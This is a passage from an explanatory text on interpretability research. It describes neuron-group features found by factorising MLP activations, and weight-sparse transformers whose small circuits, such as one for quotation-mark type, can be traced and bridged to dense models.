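If one neuron is too small and a whole layer is too large, a group of neurons might be a better unit. Shafran, Geiger and Geva (2025), in *Constructing Interpretable Features from Compositional Neuron Groups*, searched for groups in MLP activations before the down-projection. They put the activations into a matrix A, with a row for each neuron and a column for each token, and approximated it as

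A ≈ ZY.

Each column of Z describes a feature as a weighted group of neurons, and Y gives the amount of each feature at each token. These amounts can't be negative, so features can only be added together, although a neuron can have a negative weight within a feature. The method keeps the largest weights in each column of Z and sets the rest to zero, which limits the number of neurons in each group.

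The researchers tested the groups in Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 2B by amplifying one at a time and asking a language model to judge whether the resulting text expressed the intended concept fluently. The groups did better than SAE latents and often matched or exceeded difference-in-means, which uses labelled examples. They also did better than SAEs trained on the same activations with the same number of features, so the choice of where to read the MLP can't explain the whole advantage. The groups were about as good as public SAEs at detecting concepts.

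In GPT-2 Large, features for the seven days of the week shared a core of neurons, and each day also had some neurons of its own. This suggests that features of different scales can share neurons. Amplifying the core raised the scores of all seven days by 4.7–6.0. Amplifying the neurons specific to Thursday raised Thursday's score by 4.5, while the other days' scores changed by between −1.7 and +0.6. Amplifying Tuesday's own neurons raised its score by only 0.5.

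Shafran and colleagues argue that some feature splitting in SAEs may reflect how the network builds specific concepts from shared neurons. If so, "weekday" and "Thursday" are both useful units, and neither has to be a mistaken version of the other. But the study used fewer than 500 features at a time and tested them by detection and steering rather than by tracing circuits. It doesn't show whether neuron groups would make whole circuits smaller, or whether the method would work with the much larger numbers of features in typical SAEs.

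### Training the network to fit the units

The methods above look for units that suit an existing network, whereas Gao and colleagues trained networks whose features would suit small units. After each training step, they set all but the largest weights to zero. In their sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. Each neuron therefore had only a few input and output connections, which made the model less likely to spread a concept over many neurons.

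They trained these models on Python code and tested them on 20 simple tasks. For each task, they removed as many nodes as possible while keeping the error below a fixed level, replacing each removed node with its average value over the general training data. The circuits, measured mainly by their number of connections, were about 16 times smaller than those in an ordinary dense model that predicted its training data equally well. Dense models have a nonzero weight at nearly every possible connection, so some of the difference follows from making the weights sparse.

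One circuit determines whether a string should end with a single or a double quotation mark. One neuron in the first MLP detects an opening quotation mark, and another distinguishes the two types. A later attention head uses the first neuron's signal to find the mark and copies the second neuron's signal to the end of the string. The full circuit has 12 nodes and 9 connections and does the task almost perfectly. Its main components have only 41 connections to the rest of the network, so the researchers think they might have been able to find the circuit even without examples of the task.

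In more complex tasks, concepts were often still spread over several nodes that also had other functions, though much less than in dense models. Making the weights sparser also made a model of the same total size less capable. Larger models improved this trade-off, but Gao and colleagues had difficulty scaling beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping the circuits interpretable. Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of similar ability, for both training and use, and the researchers think they are unlikely ever to match the most capable models.

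In a weight-sparse transformer, which has few connections, even a single weight may be a meaningful unit. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that researchers could individually interpret a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in these models, but not in dense ones. The right size of unit therefore depends partly on the network's training.

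To apply the approach to an existing dense model, Gao and colleagues trained a sparse model alongside it, with "bridges" that translate between the two models' activations at each layer. When they changed the sparse model's signal for quotation mark type and translated the change into the dense model, the dense model became much more likely to produce the other mark. A similar edit, meant to make the dense model end a line with a colon instead of starting a new line, had a weaker effect. These are early results from a four-layer model, but they suggest that small units in a sparse network can correspond to distributed features in a dense one.
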